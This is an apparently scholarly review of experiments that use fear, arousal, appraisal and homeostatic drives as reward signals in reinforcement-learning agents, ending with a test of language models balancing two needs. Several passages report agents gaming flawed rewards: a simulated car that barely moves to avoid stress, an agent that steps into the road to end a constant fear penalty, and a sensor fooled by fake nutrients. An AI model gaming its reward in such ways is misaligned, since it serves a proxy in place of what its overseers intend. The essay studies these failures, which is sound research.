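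Brains show that multi-dimensional feedback can work in a complex animal, but its success may depend on how it came about. Evolution adjusted animals' drives over hundreds of millions of years according to whether the animals survived and reproduced. AI developers can try relatively few reward designs and have to judge most of them by other proxies for what they want. They also intend to use their systems in unprecedented situations, and even an evolved drive such as hunger can mislead people when their surroundings change.

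Brains also compute much of their own reward. Byrnes's account of human social drives depends on this, and birdsong offers a simpler example. A young male zebra finch memorises an adult's song and then practises until he can copy it, although nobody rewards him for getting it right. *Correctness is its own reward* (Gong, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) models how his brain might judge the attempts. The simulated network learns to cancel out the sound of the memorised song, so that its neurons respond mainly to mistakes. These responses were enough to train a simple reinforcement-learning agent to copy real songs. The young bird can learn without a teacher scoring each attempt, as long as he has heard the right song. An engineer who gave a robot an internal signal for kindness would likewise need a way for the robot to learn what kindness is.

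## Experiments with fear, arousal and appraisal as rewards in simulated agents

In experiments with emotional agents, the emotional agent usually had information that the ordinary one lacked, although researchers can easily give both the same information in a simulation. The designers usually measured how quickly the emotional agent learned.

### What the early experiments measured

Around 2000, Gadanho and Hallam developed a simulated robot that is a typical example from the 52 papers Moerland and colleagues reviewed. Its program kept track of variables such as hunger, pain and restlessness, used them to compute happiness, sadness, fear and anger, and rewarded the robot for positive emotion. The robot had fewer collisions and a higher average reward than one without emotions. Other results were more mixed. One emotional robot collided less but took longer to reach its destination, and combining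 two emotional methods of controlling exploration worked no better than either method alone.

A smaller group of studies examined whether the emotions looked realistic instead of examining learning. For example, they checked whether an agent's joy faded when it kept getting the same reward. A third group asked people to talk or play with an emotional robot and then fill in a questionnaire. Participants often found the robot more pleasant, more convincing or more intelligent. This is useful for designing companion robots, but a robot that people like can still do its task in a way they wouldn't want.

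The tests were also small, and most took place in simple worlds that the researchers had designed themselves. Moerland and colleagues often could not tell from a paper how its program computed emotions.

Whenever emotion changed the reward in these papers, it did so by addition:

r = r_task + r_emotion

Because the emotional term was simply added to the task reward, the learning algorithm still received one number, and a frightening shortcut could produce a higher total reward if it saved enough time. Any advantage therefore has to come from the emotional term itself, which may contain new information or may just arrive earlier and more often than the task reward.

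### Rewards built from appraisals

Appraisal-based agents usually compute the emotional term as another weighted sum:

r_emotion = φ₁ζ₁ + φ₂ζ₂ + …

Each ζ is the score on one appraisal dimension and each φ is its weight. Suppose an agent is three steps from its goal, on a square it last visited ten steps ago. The relevance formula 1/(1 + d), where d is the number of steps to the goal, gives 0.25. A common formula for recency, 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the last visit, gives 0.9. With a weight of 2 on relevance and 1 on recency, the agent gets an extra reward of 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 for that step.

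Pedro Sequeira, Francisco Melo and Ana Paiva developed the best-known version. Their 2011 design, as Moerland and colleagues describe it, had four appraisals. Novelty was high in states the agent had rarely visited, and control was high in states it had visited often. Relevance used the distance formula, and valence compared the current reward with the predicted value. They then searched for the appraisal weights that gave the best overall performance. In small worlds with food and predators, these agents did better on average than agents without appraisals.

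Having four appraisals does not guarantee four different signals. Novelty and control both depend on the number of visits, in opposite directions. If control were exactly 1 minus novelty, weights of 3 and 1 would give

3N + (1 − N) = 2N + 1

where N is the novelty score. This is the same as a single novelty bonus with a weight of 2, plus a constant reward of 1 per step. Psychologists can distinguish a lack of novelty from a sense of control, but this agent could not.

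Sequeira, Melo and Paiva (2014), in *Learning by Appraising*, argue that emotion-like rewards help agents overcome the limits of what they can perceive. For example, an agent that sees only its own square cannot tell whether it has already searched the next one, but a novelty score based on visit counts can steer it toward squares it has visited less. This is a good reason to use the signal, though it suggests that the benefit comes from memory. A fair baseline would give the ordinary agent the same visit counts as an input. It should also receive the distance estimate, as Moerland and colleagues pointed out.

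Sequeira, Melo and Paiva (2016), in *Emergence of Emotional Appraisal Signals in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, took a more interesting approach and did not choose the appraisals beforehand. They started with a population of reward functions made from ordinary ingredients, such as visit counts, predicted values and the estimated distance to a goal. Agents learned to hunt in grid worlds with these rewards. The researchers kept the reward functions whose agents caught the most prey, and altered and recombined the rest to make the next generation. Five signals emerged:

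- fitness, an estimate of the task reward for an action
- value, the predicted long-term return of the action
- advantage, the difference between the action's value and that of the best one available
- predictability, the probability of the resulting state
- novelty, based on the agent's past observations

The researchers compared these signals with psychologists' lists of appraisals only afterwards, and they found several similarities. The search had produced something like appraisals without being designed to look for emotions. This is fairly weak support for the idea that evolution and engineering may arrive at similar solutions, because the search started with visit counts and predicted values, which can easily fit broad appraisal categories such as novelty and pleasantness.

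The five signals also guided agents better than the task reward alone in larger worlds modelled on the game Pac-Man. This is one of the few tests of whether emotion-like rewards transfer to a new setting. However, the researchers searched for new weights in these worlds, so the experiment shows only that the set of signals was reusable. It did not test whether a reward function with its weights already set would also transfer. Liu and colleagues add that this approach does not deal with conflicts between objectives.

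Marklund and colleagues proved that using predicted value as a reward can make an agent linger in a promising state. These experiments would probably not have revealed this risk, because Sequeira's search would have discarded any mixture that caused this in the training worlds, where an agent that lingers catches little prey. The search does not protect against lingering in a world where opportunities are rarer.

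Newer appraisal designs can have obvious loopholes too. In *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, anxious agents lose reward when their coping potential is low, and manic agents lose reward when it is high. An agent that knows of four threats and can see one has a coping potential of 0.75. It could raise this to 1 by turning away so that it no longer sees the threat, which would make it no safer.

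*Persona, Ego, Shadow, and Self* (Litchiowong, 2026) proposes an agent with four internal quantities: valence, arousal, accumulated tension and a short-term memory of recent events. The agent uses these to choose actions, so the task reward can stay the same. The paper plans useful tests, such as switching off one component at a time, but reports no results. Its main baseline receives information only about the outside world, so it lacks the emotional agent's record of past surprises.

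### Learning to fear a catastrophe

A neural network can forget a danger it has learned to avoid. In deep Q-learning, the agent stores recent steps in a replay buffer and trains its value function on random samples from it. Once the agent has learned to stay away from a cliff, it stops adding falls to the buffer, and the old ones eventually drop out. The predicted value of the cliff edge can then drift upwards until the agent falls off again. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) argue that a large penalty for falling does not solve this, because the agent forgets the penalty along with the falls.

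Their solution adds a second network, the fear model, which estimates how likely a state is to lead to catastrophe within a set number of steps, called the fear radius. The designer only has to recognise catastrophes after they happen, such as when a game character loses a life. With a radius of 5, the program puts the last five states before each catastrophe into a danger buffer and the earlier states of that episode into a safe buffer. Catastrophes are rare, so the danger buffer can keep every state added to it. After every step, the fear model trains on a batch drawn equally from both buffers, with danger states labelled 1 and safe states labelled 0.

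The even split makes the model overestimate rare dangers. Suppose 1% of all states lead to a catastrophe within the radius, and a particular state carries this average risk. States like it are equally common in both halves of the batch, so a well-trained model will give it a fear of 0.5 rather than 0.01.

The fear model changes the target that the value function learns to predict:

y = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

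Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the new state, max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action there, F(s′) is the fear model's output, and λ is the fear factor. Lipton and colleagues leave out the discount factor in this formula. Suppose the agent steps towards the cliff, gets a reward of 0 and arrives in a state with a value of 10. If the fear factor is 5 and the fear is 0.8, the target is

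0 + 10 − 5 × 0.8 = 6

An ordinary agent would move its prediction towards 10. If another action leads to a completely safe state worth 7, the ordinary agent will still prefer the cliff, while the fearful agent will prefer the safe state. When the step itself ends in catastrophe, there is no next value to add, so the target is the reward minus the fear factor, r − λ. The researchers raised the fear factor gradually from 0 because this made training more stable.

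They also prove that fear cannot cost the agent too much reward. Let ε be the probability that the best ordinary policy is in a danger state. If every reward is between 0 and 1 and the fear model is accurate, the best policy with fear earns at least

η* − λε

per step on average, where η* is what the best ordinary policy earns. The proof is short. The best ordinary policy would lose at most λε to fear. The best policy with fear does at least as well once the penalty is included, and removing the penalty can only raise its score. A second theorem shows that the cost of errors in the fear model shrinks as the model gets more data.

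With a fear factor of 0.5 and an ε of 0.02, the agent loses at most 0.01 reward per step. But with a factor of 40, which one experiment used, the guarantee is useless once ε reaches 0.025, because the possible loss is then as large as the biggest reward. A household robot that has to cook will often be near a hot stove, so its ε may be large. The theorem also limits only the lost reward, not the number of catastrophes.

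That factor of 40 comes from a toy game called Adventure Seeker, in which a player on a hill gets more reward the higher she stands but dies if she goes over the edge. The ordinary network first learned to play well, then began always walking uphill. Every agent with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. With a small radius, some fear models reacted only in the last five moves, when it was too late to save the pole. With a radius of 20, the warnings came earlier and more gradually, and the fearful agents did much better than the ordinary ones.

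Lipton and colleagues also tested three Atari games, with a radius of 5 and a fear factor of 0.5. Fearful agents scored higher than ordinary ones in all three. In Asteroids they also died less often. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the ordinary agent never scored in the time available, while the fearful agent improved rapidly. But in Seaquest the fearful agent died about as often as the ordinary one. The researchers suspect it accepted deaths in exchange for points, which is possible when rewards are added together.

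In a control experiment on the toy tasks, extra practice on stored catastrophes did not help the ordinary network. Remembering the catastrophes was therefore not enough, and the agent seems to have needed a warning in the states that came before them. The paper does not describe a similar comparison for Atari.

The fear model is in effect a hazard detector. Perhaps its most fear-like feature is that it overestimates rare dangers, but Lipton and colleagues did not compare it with a model that estimates the risks accurately.

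### A price for fear or a limit on it

Some recent driving systems set a limit on fear, whereas Lipton's agent can accept any amount of it for enough reward. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) defines fear as a prediction of dangerous or highly uncertain outcomes. The car maximises its task reward while keeping its average fear within a tolerable range. The designer can then set an acceptable level of fear without deciding how many minutes of travel time a given amount of fear is worth.

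An average can hide a brief spike in fear, though. A car with no fear for 99 steps and a fear of 1 on the next averages only 0.01. During learning, the system also turns the limit back into a weighted penalty inside the value estimate. The designers scale this penalty so that any unsafe trajectory gets a lower value than a safe one. This is much like giving safety a very large weight in a scalar reward, and it works only for violations that the signal detects.

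*Brain-SAD* (2026) describes an earlier driving system, FNI-RL, that trains two agents against each other. One maximises reward while keeping its total fear below a bound, and the other tries to cause as much fear as possible. *Brain-SAD* objects that this fear depends only on the current state and not on what the car does next, so braking and accelerating in front of the same pedestrian would be equally frightening. *Brain-SAD* uses a dynamic fear constraint instead.

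### Fear taught from short clips

Lipton's agent has to experience catastrophes before it can fear them, which is expensive for a real robot. Children often learn about dangers from their parents instead. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, tried to imitate this in a simulation called Sidewalk. The agent has to walk along a pavement to a goal. If it steps into the road, the episode ends without any penalty, so an ordinary agent gets no direct sign that the road is bad.

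The researchers made 38 short clips of an agent taking three steps towards the road, and 38 of an agent doing something safe. A memory network learned to tell them apart. While the new agent explored, the network compared its latest three images with the clips and estimated the probability that it was heading for danger. If the probability exceeded a threshold, the agent lost reward. At a threshold of 0.25, the agent loses reward for anything slightly similar to the dangerous clips, and at 0.95 it loses reward only for close matches.

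Another agent used a fear signal trained on only the last image of each clip. The table shows averages over five runs of 1,000 episodes.

| Agent | Steps per episode (maximum 150) | Total fear penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fear | 115.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fear of single images | 60.8 | −29.6 | 0.000 |
| Fear of clips, threshold 0.25 | 128.7 | −6.2 | 0.001 |
| Fear of clips, threshold 0.60 | 135.4 | −3.6 | 0.000 |
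| Fear of clips, threshold 0.95 | 108.0 | −9.5 | 0.001 |

Fear kept the agents alive longer at the two lower thresholds, but hardly any reached the goal, and their task reward stayed near zero. Another method, which started from a known good policy, scored 0.769. Episode length is a poor measure of success here because an agent that turned in circles on the pavement would survive all 150 steps.

Sanchez and colleagues liken the agent with the lowest threshold to people with generalised anxiety disorder, who treat harmless details as signs of danger. They expected this agent to live longest and to find the goal least often. They report that it had the longest episodes, but in their data the agent with the middle threshold did, and the ranges of the two overlap. The low-threshold agent also found the goal more consistently than the middle one. Avoidance varied with the threshold, but the pattern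 does not fit the theory of anxiety very well.

The agent with the single-image signal is more informative about reward hacking. The designers had added the signal to keep the agent out of the road, but it penalized the agent by about 0.49 at every step, whatever the agent did. At that rate, the agent would have lost 73 points by surviving a full episode. Walking into the road was the quickest way to stop the losses, and the agent's episodes became about half as long as those of the agent without fear.

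This also makes it a weak baseline for the clip method, which was given three images. A fair baseline would use the same three images and the same 76 examples, with an ordinary classifier to decide when to apply a penalty.

### A driver's pulse as a reward

People's bodies can react to danger before anything goes wrong. When someone is startled or anxious, blood moves from the fingers to the muscles and vital organs, so each heartbeat produces a smaller pulse in the fingertip. *Visceral Machines* (McDuff and Kapoor, 2018) used this reaction to train a simulated car.

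Four experienced drivers each spent about 20 minutes steering a virtual car through a maze while a sensor recorded their pulse. This produced just over 100,000 images, each with a pulse reading between 0 and 1. A neural network trained to predict the reading from the image gave low values in tight turns and close to walls. The typical error on the part of each recording held back for testing was between 0.10 and 0.19, much lower than that of random guessing, which is a weak baseline. The main experiments used the network trained on the first driver, which had the largest error of the four.

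The car's reward was

w × r + (1 − w) × p

where r is the task reward, p is the predicted pulse and w is a weight between 0 and 1. McDuff and Kapoor tried three tasks: driving fast, getting far from the start, and reaching a goal. A crash ended the episode with a task reward of −10. They ran each setting ten times and judged the results by the task reward alone, which is a sensible precaution, since otherwise the car with the extra signal would get credit for the signal itself.

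In all three tasks, combining the task reward with the predicted pulse led to faster learning than the task reward alone. A weight of about 0.25 on the task reward worked well, so most of the reward came from the predicted pulse. But with a weight near 0, the car learned to avoid stress by hardly moving. This harmless form of reward hacking shows that the pulse signal could not specify the task by itself.

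The researchers also tried fading out the pulse signal. Its weight was 1 divided by the episode number, so it made up the whole reward in the first episode but only about 1% by episode 95. Cars trained this way went longer without crashing than those trained with a constant weight of 0.25. The signal seems to have been most useful early in training, when the cars were learning not to crash. By the end, the cars were training on almost exactly the original reward, which already punished collisions.

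McDuff and Kapoor wondered whether their network had simply learned to measure the distance to the wall. To test this, they replaced the predicted pulse with

1 − e^(−d)

where d is the exact distance. The car with the pulse network did better, both in task reward and in time without a crash. They suggest that the network had picked up more of the context, such as the risk of turning at high speed.

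This is one of the better controls in the field, but it does not give both cars the same information. The distance formula does not account for turns, and it barely changes beyond a short distance from the wall. It rises from 0 at the wall to 0.63 at a distance of 1 and 0.95 at a distance of 3. A different scale might have worked better. A stronger control would be a network of the same size that used the same images to predict how soon the car would crash. If the pulse still gave better results, it would have provided information that a record of crashes could not.

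### Players' reported excitement

Arousal is harder to use as a reward because it can be high when things are going either well or badly. *Play with Emotion* (Barthet, Khalifa and colleagues, 2022) used a rally-driving game whose players had watched replays of their races and marked how aroused they felt from moment to moment. From 108 sessions, the researchers selected those of 27 expert players, all of whom had reached the maximum score of 16.

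To estimate how arousing a new situation would be, the program found the five most similar moments in the recordings and averaged their arousal ratings, giving closer matches more weight. It could then reward an agent for high arousal, or for feeling the way experts felt at the same point in the race. For the second version, the score at each moment was

(1 − |h − t|)²

where h is the agent's estimated arousal and t is the experts' average. If the experts were at 0.5 and the agent was at 0.7, it scored 0.64.

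The agents learned through a search method that keeps an archive of situations reached so far. The method returns to one of them, tries some random actions, and saves any situation that is new or better than before. Barthet and colleagues repeated each experiment three times.

| What the search rewarded | Final score out of 16, with 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Game score | 12.3 ± 0.5 |
| High arousal | 3.0 ± 2.4 |
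| Matching the experts' arousal | 11.0 ± 2.4 |
| Matching it, with less weight where players disagreed | 9.3 ± 2.1 |
| Staying within the experts' usual range of arousal | 8.0 ± 0.0 |
| Game score, with the search steered towards situations that matched the experts' arousal | 13.3 ± 0.5 |

The agent rewarded for high arousal drove erratically and spent 60% of its time off the road. The researchers think players rated their own mistakes as highly arousing, probably out of frustration, so the agent recreated them. Nobody had proposed this reward as a way to win races, but the result illustrates what may happen when a company rewards a system for exciting its users.

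The agent rewarded for matching the experts' arousal did surprisingly well, nearly equalling the one trained on the game score, although its reward did not include the score. But this success depended on whose arousal it matched. In related experiments with weaker players, agents that imitated arousal alone did not become competent. The experts' ratings evidently contained information about good driving, because a player who is calm on the straight and excited in the loop is probably on the track at the right time. Copying the experts' speed or position might have taught the agent as much or more.

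In the last row of the table, arousal influenced only which situation the search returned to next. It was not part of the reward, and the agent still tried to maximise the game score. This gave the best result, but the intervals for 12.3 and 13.3 overlap slightly, and a second method of steering reached only 12.7. Barthet and colleagues describe their findings as validating Damasio's hypothesis in games. The findings may show only that information from skilled players helped the search find good driving. To show that emotion mattered, they would have needed to compare this search with one steered by an equally informative but unemotional record of the same players.

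### Disgust and broken norms

Disgust has received very little attention, although a contamination signal seems a natural addition to fear for a household robot. In their survey, Moerland and colleagues found just two papers that implemented disgust, both as part of the standard set of six emotions. In one, a robot showed its emotions through gestures, voice and facial expressions, but the emotions had no effect on its learning. In the other, happiness determined the reward, surprise and fear adjusted how the agents learned, and anger affected how randomly they acted, but the survey lists no such role for disgust. Neither the survey nor any of the newer experiments described here includes a controlled test of disgust as a reward.

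Signals for broken social norms have worked slightly better. In one group of the surveyed studies, several agents played games in which they could cooperate or exploit each other. An agent became angry if it cooperated while the others did not, and fearful if it exploited others who were cooperating. Both emotions lowered its reward. These agents learned to cooperate and earned more on average. The rule works in a simple game because the program can detect exactly who cooperated. Li and colleagues note that in ordinary life, social emotions have no measure as clear as a battery level.

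Contamination would be easier to test than most norms. Unlike the danger of a hot stove, it spreads by contact and remains after its source is gone. A robot that looks only at the counter in front of it cannot tell whether the cloth in its hand has touched raw chicken, so any useful signal needs a record of what has touched what. A fair experiment would give two robots the same record. One would lose reward in proportion to the estimated risk of infection, and the other would get a more disgust-like penalty that stayed high after even brief contact. Researchers would give both the same amount of training, then count the germs on the plates in kitchens that neither robot had seen.

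## Experiments that keep separate needs separate

Designers have usually added fear or arousal to a task reward that keeps growing as the agent does more of the task. Bodily needs have limits. Food is good for a hungry animal, useless to a full one and eventually harmful. With a reward modelled on these needs, an agent can learn when to stop. An agent with several needs also has to divide its time among them, so researchers have used such agents to test whether to combine the needs before or after learning.

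### Reward as relief

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, describe the body as a list of levels, such as glucose and temperature, each with its own set point. The drive is the overall distance from the set points:

D = (|d₁|ⁿ + |d₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Here d₁ is the deviation of the first variable, d₂ that of the second, and so on. n and m determine how steeply the drive grows. The reward for a step is the drive before it minus the drive after it.

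Suppose n is 4 and m is 2, and an animal is 3 units short of water and 1 unit short of food. Its drive is √(81 + 1), or about 9.06. One unit of water reduces the drive to √(16 + 1), or about 4.12, and earns a reward of about 4.9. One unit of food reduces it only to √81, or 9, and earns about 0.06. If the animal weren't thirsty, the same food would earn 1. Keramati and Gutkin count this effect of thirst as a strength of the formula, because strong needs suppress weaker ones in real animals. For example, hunger inhibits sexual behaviour, and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

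The reward also shrinks as the need is met, then turns negative. If water is the only need and the animal is 3 units short, the first three units earn 5, 3 and 1, and the next two earn −1 and −3. An agent that got one point for every unit would keep drinking forever.

An agent also can't gain reward by creating a need in order to satisfy it. If it starts at its set point and lets the deviation grow to 3, it loses 9, then gets 9 back when it corrects the deviation. With a discount factor of 0.95 and one step between the two, the total is −9 + 8.55 = −0.45. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, as long as the agent discounts future rewards, the policy that maximizes reward also minimizes the discounted sum of the agent's drives. Without discounting, the gains and losses would cancel exactly, and the agent would be indifferent between a steady body and large swings that end at the same level.

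This protects against one kind of reward hacking, but it depends on accurate measurement. Keramati and Gutkin assume that an animal judges food by taste and smell before digesting it, so the reward is based on an estimate of the food's effect. The sweetener saccharin tastes nutritious but contains no calories. If an animal is 3 units short of energy and each sip tastes like 1 unit, the formula gives a reward of 5 for the first sip. The animal is still 3 units short afterwards, so every later sip also earns 5. A household robot whose charging sensor registered current that never reached the battery would have the same problem.

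A smooth drive can also give an agent negative feedback before it reaches a fatal state. Keramati and Gutkin simulated 100,000 agents that started 30 units from their set point and could move one unit at a time. None got further than 61 units away in 1,500 steps, because each step in the wrong direction brought a small punishment. This works only for dangers that build up gradually. It wouldn't help an agent approaching a cliff, because the last step before the edge is no more unpleasant than the one before it.

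All of this uses a single reward, since the drive combines the needs before the agent learns anything. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) treats the problem as maximising a non-linear function of a running stock, such as the body's current levels. The agent therefore has to know those levels, just as an agent rewarded for the minimum of two totals has to know both totals. The paper also considers a version that penalises only shortfalls, which would suit a household robot's safety reading better than a set point, since its owners are unlikely to object to extra safety.

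### One learner against four

*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared an agent that combines its needs early with one that combines them late. Both lived in a grid world with four resources, each concentrated around a different place. Each agent saw its own four internal levels, one for each resource, and the amount of every resource in the three-by-three block of squares around it. Moving to a square raised each level by the amount of the matching resource there, and every level fell by 0.004 per step. The levels started at 0.5 and had a set point of 5. Resources never ran out, but an agent that stayed beside one would slowly run short of the other three. Each agent learned over a single life of 30,000 steps.

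The ordinary agent was a deep Q-network, a neural network that predicts the return of each action. Its reward was the reduction in Keramati and Gutkin's combined drive, with exponents of 4 and 2. The modular agent had four smaller networks, one for each need, and each was rewarded only for reducing its own drive. The agent added the four networks' predictions for each action and took the action with the highest total.

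To make the comparison fair, Dulberg and colleagues gave both agents the same observations and about 1.09 million adjustable parameters each. They tuned the ordinary agent's settings, including its discount factor, and then used the same settings for the modular agent. They judged both agents by how far the four levels strayed from their set points in the second half of the run.

Dulberg and colleagues first varied how long the agents explored. Both agents began by moving at random, and the share of random moves fell to 1% over a period set between 1 and 10,000 steps. The ordinary agent did better with longer periods. The length made little difference to the modular agent, which did at least as well as the best ordinary agents even when the period was a single step. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that pursuing one need also provides exploration for the others. When thirst leads the agent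 to water, the network for hunger learns about places that hunger alone would not have led the agent to visit.

In the other experiment, the researchers fixed the fourth internal level at 20 halfway through the run. Neither agent had encountered such a high value before, and neither could change it. The ordinary agent's three other levels were disturbed and did not clearly recover, while the modular agent kept its levels stable. The modular agent had also stabilised sooner at the start, when the ordinary one overshot its set points. These results are averages over 50 agents of each type.

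*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023) extends the work to a wider range of environments. Modular agents again explored without outside help, coped better with changes in their surroundings, and maintained their balance better as the number of needs grew. According to the paper's analysis, the last two advantages come from better exploration and more efficient internal representations.

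### How fair was the comparison?

The two agents in the 2022 experiment differed in what they had to minimize as well as in when they combined their needs. With exponents of 4 and 2, the drive for a single need is the square of its deviation. The modular agent's four networks therefore had to reduce a sum of squared deviations, while the ordinary agent had to reduce the square root of a sum of fourth powers. The same improvement can produce very different rewards under these two formulas.

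| Improvement | Reward from the combined drive | Sum of the separate rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Larger deviation falls from 3 to 2, while the other is 1 | 4.9 | 5 |
| Smaller deviation falls from 1 to 0, while the other is 3 | 0.06 | 1 |
| A deviation falls from 3 to 2, while another variable is stuck 15 from its set point | 0.14 | 5 |

The last row is the test with the fixed level, since 20 is 15 more than the set point of 5. Dulberg and colleagues note that a level that never changes contributes no reward. But if the ordinary agent's reward still followed the formula, that level added 15⁴, or 50,625, under the square root. Improvements in the agent's other needs would then have earned it much less reward, while three of the modular agent's networks got the same rewards as before. The unfamiliar input may have disturbed the ordinary agent at first, and the weaker reward could explain why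 it did not recover.

An easy control would be an ordinary agent rewarded for reducing the sum of squares. The stuck level would add a constant 225 to the drive before and after each step, so it would cancel out of the reward. If this agent also recovered, the problem would have been the formula for combining the needs, and a single scalar reward would have been enough.

A second control would train four networks on the combined reward to test whether having several networks helps by itself. According to *An Arbitration Control for an Ensemble of Diversified DQN variants* (2025), groups of different value functions can help an agent adapt to new tasks without forgetting old ones. One such method, bootstrapped DQN, trains several networks on different samples of the same experience. The four control networks might therefore gain some of the same robustness, although they would probably explore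 less than four networks with conflicting goals.

The modular design also has a weakness that this grid world was unlikely to reveal. In the usual form of Q-learning, each network predicts future reward as if it alone will choose the agent's actions from the next step on. Suppose an agent can open only one of two doors. Behind one is food worth 1 to the hunger network, and behind the other is water worth 1 to the thirst network. Opening either door has a total value of 1. If the agent waits for a step, each network's prediction assumes that its own door will be opened next, so waiting has a total value of 2γ, where γ is the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.95, that is 1.9, and the agent waits forever. Dulberg and colleagues used 0.5, at which waiting and opening a door are tied. The problem disappears if each network learns to predict the results of the whole agent's choices,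 but its predictions then depend on the other needs too.

The agent still scalarises, because it adds its values with equal weights before acting, so it can miss solutions in concave parts of the Pareto front, as weighted sums do. Squaring each deviation first helps, because a shortfall of 4 units in one resource then counts as 16, while shortfalls of 2 units in each of two resources count as 8 in total.

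The advantage, if it survives better controls, is in learning and adaptation. The experiment could not show whether separate needs make reward hacking less likely, because all four drives measured exactly what the researchers wanted and neither agent had a flawed proxy to exploit.

### Two nutrients and a body

A single learner can balance several needs in a more complicated setting if its reward has a suitable shape. In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated four-legged animal that had to control eight joints and find red and blue food. Each ball of food raised one of two nutrient levels by 0.1, and both levels fell by 0.00015 at every step. At 20 steps per second, one ball offset about 33 seconds of loss in that nutrient. The animal died if either level fell below −1 or rose above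 1, so it could die from eating too little or too much.

The animal's main reward was 100 times the reduction in the sum of the two squared deviations. A sum of this kind would have been a fairer baseline for Dulberg's modular agent. Yoshida and colleagues also subtracted small penalties for tilting the body and using force at the joints. The animal got no reward for walking or approaching food, and had to learn both as ways to control its nutrients.

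The researchers wanted to know whether such an agent would compromise in the way real animals do when no available food has the right balance. Suppose an animal needs 10 units each of red and blue nutrients, but its only food contains twice as much red as blue. Biologists have described three typical responses:

- Closest distance: the animal stops at the point nearest to its target, which is 12 red and 6 blue.
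- Equal distance: it exceeds the red target by as much as it misses the blue one, and eats about 13.3 red and 6.7 blue.
- No interaction: it ignores the excess of one nutrient and eats until it has enough of the other, which means 20 red and 10 blue.

Yoshida and colleagues reproduced all three patterns with the same reward function by changing how the simulated body processed food. To produce the equal distance pattern, for example, they let the body use a surplus of one nutrient to make up for a shortage of the other. The agents' long-term diet also shifted when they gave the two needs different weights.

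How an agent trades off its needs therefore depends on the weights and on how the body turns events into readings, as well as on which needs it has.

### Soft maximin and safety thresholds

Set points suit food and temperature, but a robot's owners may want as much cleaning as they can get without serious harm. Roland Pihlakas and two colleagues developed a combination rule for such cases, called soft maximin because it gives most attention to whichever objective is doing worst. The agent learns a separate prediction for each objective, passes each one through a curved function, and adds the results. The best-performing function in their experiments was

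f(x) = ln(1 + x) if x is above 0, and 1 − e^(−x) otherwise

The curved function gives each extra point of gain less weight and each extra point of loss more. Suppose a careless way of cleaning scores 4 on the task and −2 on safety, while a careful way scores 1 and 0. With a plain sum, the careless way ranks higher, with a total of 2 against 1. With the curved function, the careless way gets 1.61 − 6.39, or −4.78, and the careful way gets 0.69. A large enough gain can still outweigh a loss, but the gain needed rises quickly as the loss grows. Making up for −2 on safety takes a task score of about 594, and making up for −5 takes a score with 65 digits.

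The researchers compared this with a thresholded method, which puts safety first until safety reaches a set level and then considers only the task. The method is a softer form of the strict priority that no scalar reward can fully represent. It needs a suitable threshold and treats all safety values above that threshold as equal.

The researchers tested both methods in four small grid worlds with possible side effects. In the first, the agent carries bottles along a corridor and may drop them, and dropped bottles break permanently. In the second, it can pick dropped bottles up again. In the third, it has to move a box out of its way without pushing it into a corner. In the fourth, it can reach the goal in 6 moves by leaving doors open behind it, in 8 by closing them, or in 10 by walking around them. The agent received one reward for the task and another for side effects. The researchers judged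 it by a third score that it never saw, which included a penalty of 50 for each bottle left on the floor. This hidden score served as a gold reward, which studies of separate needs rarely have.

The thresholded method reached the best possible result in all four worlds by the end of training, so soft maximin could only improve performance during training. It did so most clearly in the world with breakable bottles. In some runs in that world, the thresholded agent stopped making progress on deliveries around episode 2,000 and caught up only around episode 4,000. While it was still exploring, it rated any action that would finish the job as too risky, so it did nothing useful. Soft maximin's performance also fell when the researchers rounded its inputs more and more coarsely, which supports their view that a smooth function helps an agent learn.

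When the task reward was multiplied by factors from 0.01 to 100, soft maximin performed better overall during training in three of the four worlds. The thresholded method was better in the world with the box. Soft maximin's advantage was weaker when the scale of the side-effect reward changed: it was significantly better in 5 of 16 comparisons and worse in 2. The researchers had expected its advantage to be greatest when scales changed, but concluded that the evidence did not support this.

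Both methods used the same two signals, so their differences came from how they combined them. Soft maximin also did better overall than a plain sum, although the sum used equal weights rather than tuned ones. In a separate test with food and water in different places, an agent with a plain sum settled beside one of them to avoid travelling, while an agent with soft maximin went back and forth.

The rule's ranking can depend on where the designer puts zero. In the cleaning example, suppose the designer records safety as 10 minus the harm, so the careless way scores 8 and the careful way scores 10. The outcomes are the same as before, but the rule now ranks the careless way higher, at 3.81 to 3.09. A plain sum would keep its original ranking, because both totals would rise by 10.

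Pihlakas and colleagues also suggested that soft maximin might reduce reward hacking, since an agent gains little by pushing one measure very high while another gets worse. They left this for later work, and none of their experiments gave the agent a flawed measure it could keep exploiting.

### Language models with two needs

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models can balance several needs without special training. At each of 100 steps, the model read the current levels and its latest rewards as text, then replied with how much to consume or harvest. Earlier steps stayed in the conversation. The paper tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024, so the results may not hold for today's stronger models.

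Both models largely succeeded when they had to keep one internal level near a target. They replaced what random changes took away and waited when the level was too high. When they had to manage two independent levels, both often started well and then failed. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both levels close to their target of 100 for about 40 steps, then consumed more and more of the second resource and ended with that level 227 above its target. In another run, it raised its consumption by 5 at a time, from 15 to 325, and finished almost 11,000 above the target.

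In another test, the model could collect up to 10 units per step in total of two resources, with no limit on how much it accumulated. Each further unit of a resource earned less than the one before, so the best strategy was to keep the totals roughly equal. Claude 3.5 Haiku ended one run with 1,076 units of the first and 154 of the second. The models did considerably better when given a sentence saying that it was beneficial to balance the two, but some runs still failed.

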